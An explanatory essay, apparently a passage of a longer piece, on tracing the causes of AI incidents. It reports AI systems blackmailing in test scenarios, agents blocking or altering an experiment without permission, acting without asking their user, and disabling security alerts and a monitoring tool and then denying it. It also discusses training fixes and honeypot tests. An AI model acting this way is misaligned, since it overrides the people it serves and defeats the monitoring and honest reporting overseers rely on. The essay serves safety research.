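| None | | 22% |
| Examples of the model resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
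| Similar examples that also discuss the model's values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped little unless they also included good reasons for it. To produce these reasons, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction to think about ethics, openness and human oversight while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instruction before training on those responses.

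In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. This data worked as well as 28 times as much text about the model's own temptations. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that step.

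In a separate experiment, a larger collection of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to the harmlessness training also made a small but significant improvement.

Training on situations similar to the test lowered the honeypot scores but not the rate of misconduct in a broader audit, where the model trained on advice did better. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have thought the two fixes equally good.

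Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail in the original test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and its blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5. Later models did not have that training, so their scores are more informative, but their pretraining data may have included discussion of the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models from before the scenario was published.

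The zeros also cover only one kind of misconduct. In the scenario where Lynch and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaging an AI experiment, Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 5, though both told the team.

### What a successful fix shows about the cause

Aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin, and training on the advice data may likewise prevent misconduct that started for another reason. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the fall in misconduct from 22% to 1% means that at least 95% of it would not have happened if the model had received this training. The absence of the training was therefore a necessary factor in nearly all of those runs, just as the lack of a sprinkler was part of what caused Mackie's house fire. This is enough to choose a fix, but not to identify what started the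 misconduct.

The fix could have worked under any of the three explanations. Good advice might fill a gap in the safety training, but it might also outweigh a faulty reward or a bad habit from capability training. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments in which the explanations predict different results, such as retraining a model without the suspected rewards.

Anthropic went further on social media, stating that the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. In *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critic objects that the research does not establish this. ("Hyperstition" means that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) The critic offers two other explanations. The model might have drawn on stories about humans and played the disgruntled employee in a plot that strongly suggested blackmail. Or reinforcement learning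 might have given it a weak drive for power, and it could recognise that blackmail would serve that drive. Many positive stories could have overwhelmed either tendency.

A commenter replied that the stories do provide evidence, because they show that what a model learns from text can still affect its behaviour after later training. The commenter added that the best fix need not target the cause, since evil AIs in fiction could be the source of the behaviour even if advice about ethics is the better remedy.

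Both have a point, because they are defending different claims. There is fairly good evidence that safety training failed to override habits from pretraining, but weak evidence that those habits came from stories about evil AIs in particular. Removing such text is a more direct test. Tice and colleagues (2026) removed almost all discussion of AI from the pretraining text of a model with about 7 billion parameters, and its behaviour improved only modestly. Adding positive text about AI helped far more. If the same holds for Claude, adding something that counteracts the suspected cause would be a better fix than removing it.

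### Two incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the behaviour to an update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it named, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

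Ablation is the right kind of test, and the timing of the update supports the result. But in its statement, xAI gave no failure rates and did not say whether it had removed the lines one at a time or together, so each line might have been necessary, or any one might have been enough. xAI also removed the old code and restructured the whole system at the same time, so we cannot tell from Grok's better behaviour afterwards which change mattered.

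Other factors may have been necessary too. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that a few days earlier xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and that Grok's training probably played a part. A differently trained model might have followed all three lines without praising Hitler. Even so, deleting a few lines took little time or effort, so they were a sensible first place to intervene.

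In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had switched off security alerts and another had removed a monitoring tool and then denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company had no "satisfying explanation" yet, but it was working to make monitoring harder to disable. That could prevent a repeat whatever the agents' motives were, because an agent cannot switch off a monitor it has no way to reach.

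### Whether accidents have root causes

Some safety researchers think nobody should look for a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that naming one is fundamentally wrong, because serious accidents in complex systems require several small failures at once, each necessary but not sufficient alone. He thought people single out one cause because they need somewhere to place blame.

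The engineer Nancy Leveson objected in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Investigators think the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software had both met their requirements. Leveson traces such accidents to weak control over how the parts interact, and she counts the decisions of managers and regulators as part of that control. She also thinks the point at which an investigator stops asking why is arbitrary.

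Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed why-because analysis in the 1990s to investigate accidents in aviation and other fields. The analyst draws a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. For each effect, the analyst checks that every listed cause was necessary and that all of them together were enough to produce it. The graph usually shows many causes, and the analyst does not have to call any of them the root.

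For the leaked file, M passes the first test, but A and W fail it because of overdetermination. M alone fails the second test, since the agent does not use the mail tool to send a confidential file unless something prompts it to. The analyst can add the missing cause, "something prompts the agent to send the file", with A and W as two ways for that to happen.

Cook's description of an accident amounts to a single sufficient set of many factors. Removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so he is right that the facts give no reason to single one out. A company can still choose the factor that is cheapest to remove, without claiming that it is the only cause. If there are several sufficient sets, a necessary set may have to contain more than one factor, which also fits Cook's warning against looking for just one.

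Leveson's objection is harder to answer, because a list of factors that are either present or absent is a poor description of an organisation that changes over time. This is true even if the analyst lists a weak approval policy alongside the mail tool and asks why the policy was weak. Employees who approve a hundred harmless messages a day may stop reading them, so the 2% error rate assumed above could rise to 20% within a year. The best fix might then change, even though the necessary sets would stay the same.

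Her point about wider controls also applies to published explanations. In *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a specialist in verification and validation (checking a system against its requirements) discusses a model that acted without asking the user first. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already required the model to ask. OpenAI did not mention that requirement in its public incident report, and one of its fixes was to train the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. The specialist sees this as a warning sign of a faulty process, because OpenAI's tests had missed a breach of an existing rule. Improving memory might fix this model but leave the same gap in testing for the next one.

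### What public incident records can support

Most outsiders have to rely on news reports, which rarely contain enough detail for any of these tests. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to label the technical causes of events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. They assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of the first 41 incidents they labelled, and marked 51% of their labels as only "potential". Those labels also covered each system's purpose, which is nearly always known, so the share of causes that were uncertain was probably higher than 51%.

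When an incident report leaves out technical details, the people labelling it infer a likely cause from expert knowledge and earlier incidents involving similar systems. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it limits what anyone can learn by counting causes. If one cause turns up repeatedly in the database, that may partly be because early guesses influenced later ones.

Automation can produce more labels without adding the missing facts. In a 2024 course project, Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, as a way to handle large numbers of them. The OECD runs an incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries of the news. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), concerns a company reorganisation. It explains why the monitor counts the event as an incident or hazard, which is different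 from explaining what caused any harm.

Incident records also lack the runs in which nothing went wrong. If 60 of 100 reported leaks involved ambiguous instructions, that does not show that ambiguity raises the risk, because 60% of all instructions might be ambiguous. Calculating even a lower bound on the probability of necessity requires failure rates both for runs with the factor and for runs without it.

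Such records are more useful for disproving claims. One well-documented leak by an agent without a mail tool would show that mail tools are not necessary for leaks in general. Investigators can also use the records to find factors they would not have thought to list, and other companies can learn of routes they have not closed.

To find out which factors were necessary for an incident, investigators need material that only the companies involved hold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request. For the leaked file, investigators would need at least the model version, the full instructions, the agent's permissions and the web page as the agent saw it. They could then remove one factor, run the agent again many times and see whether the file still went out.
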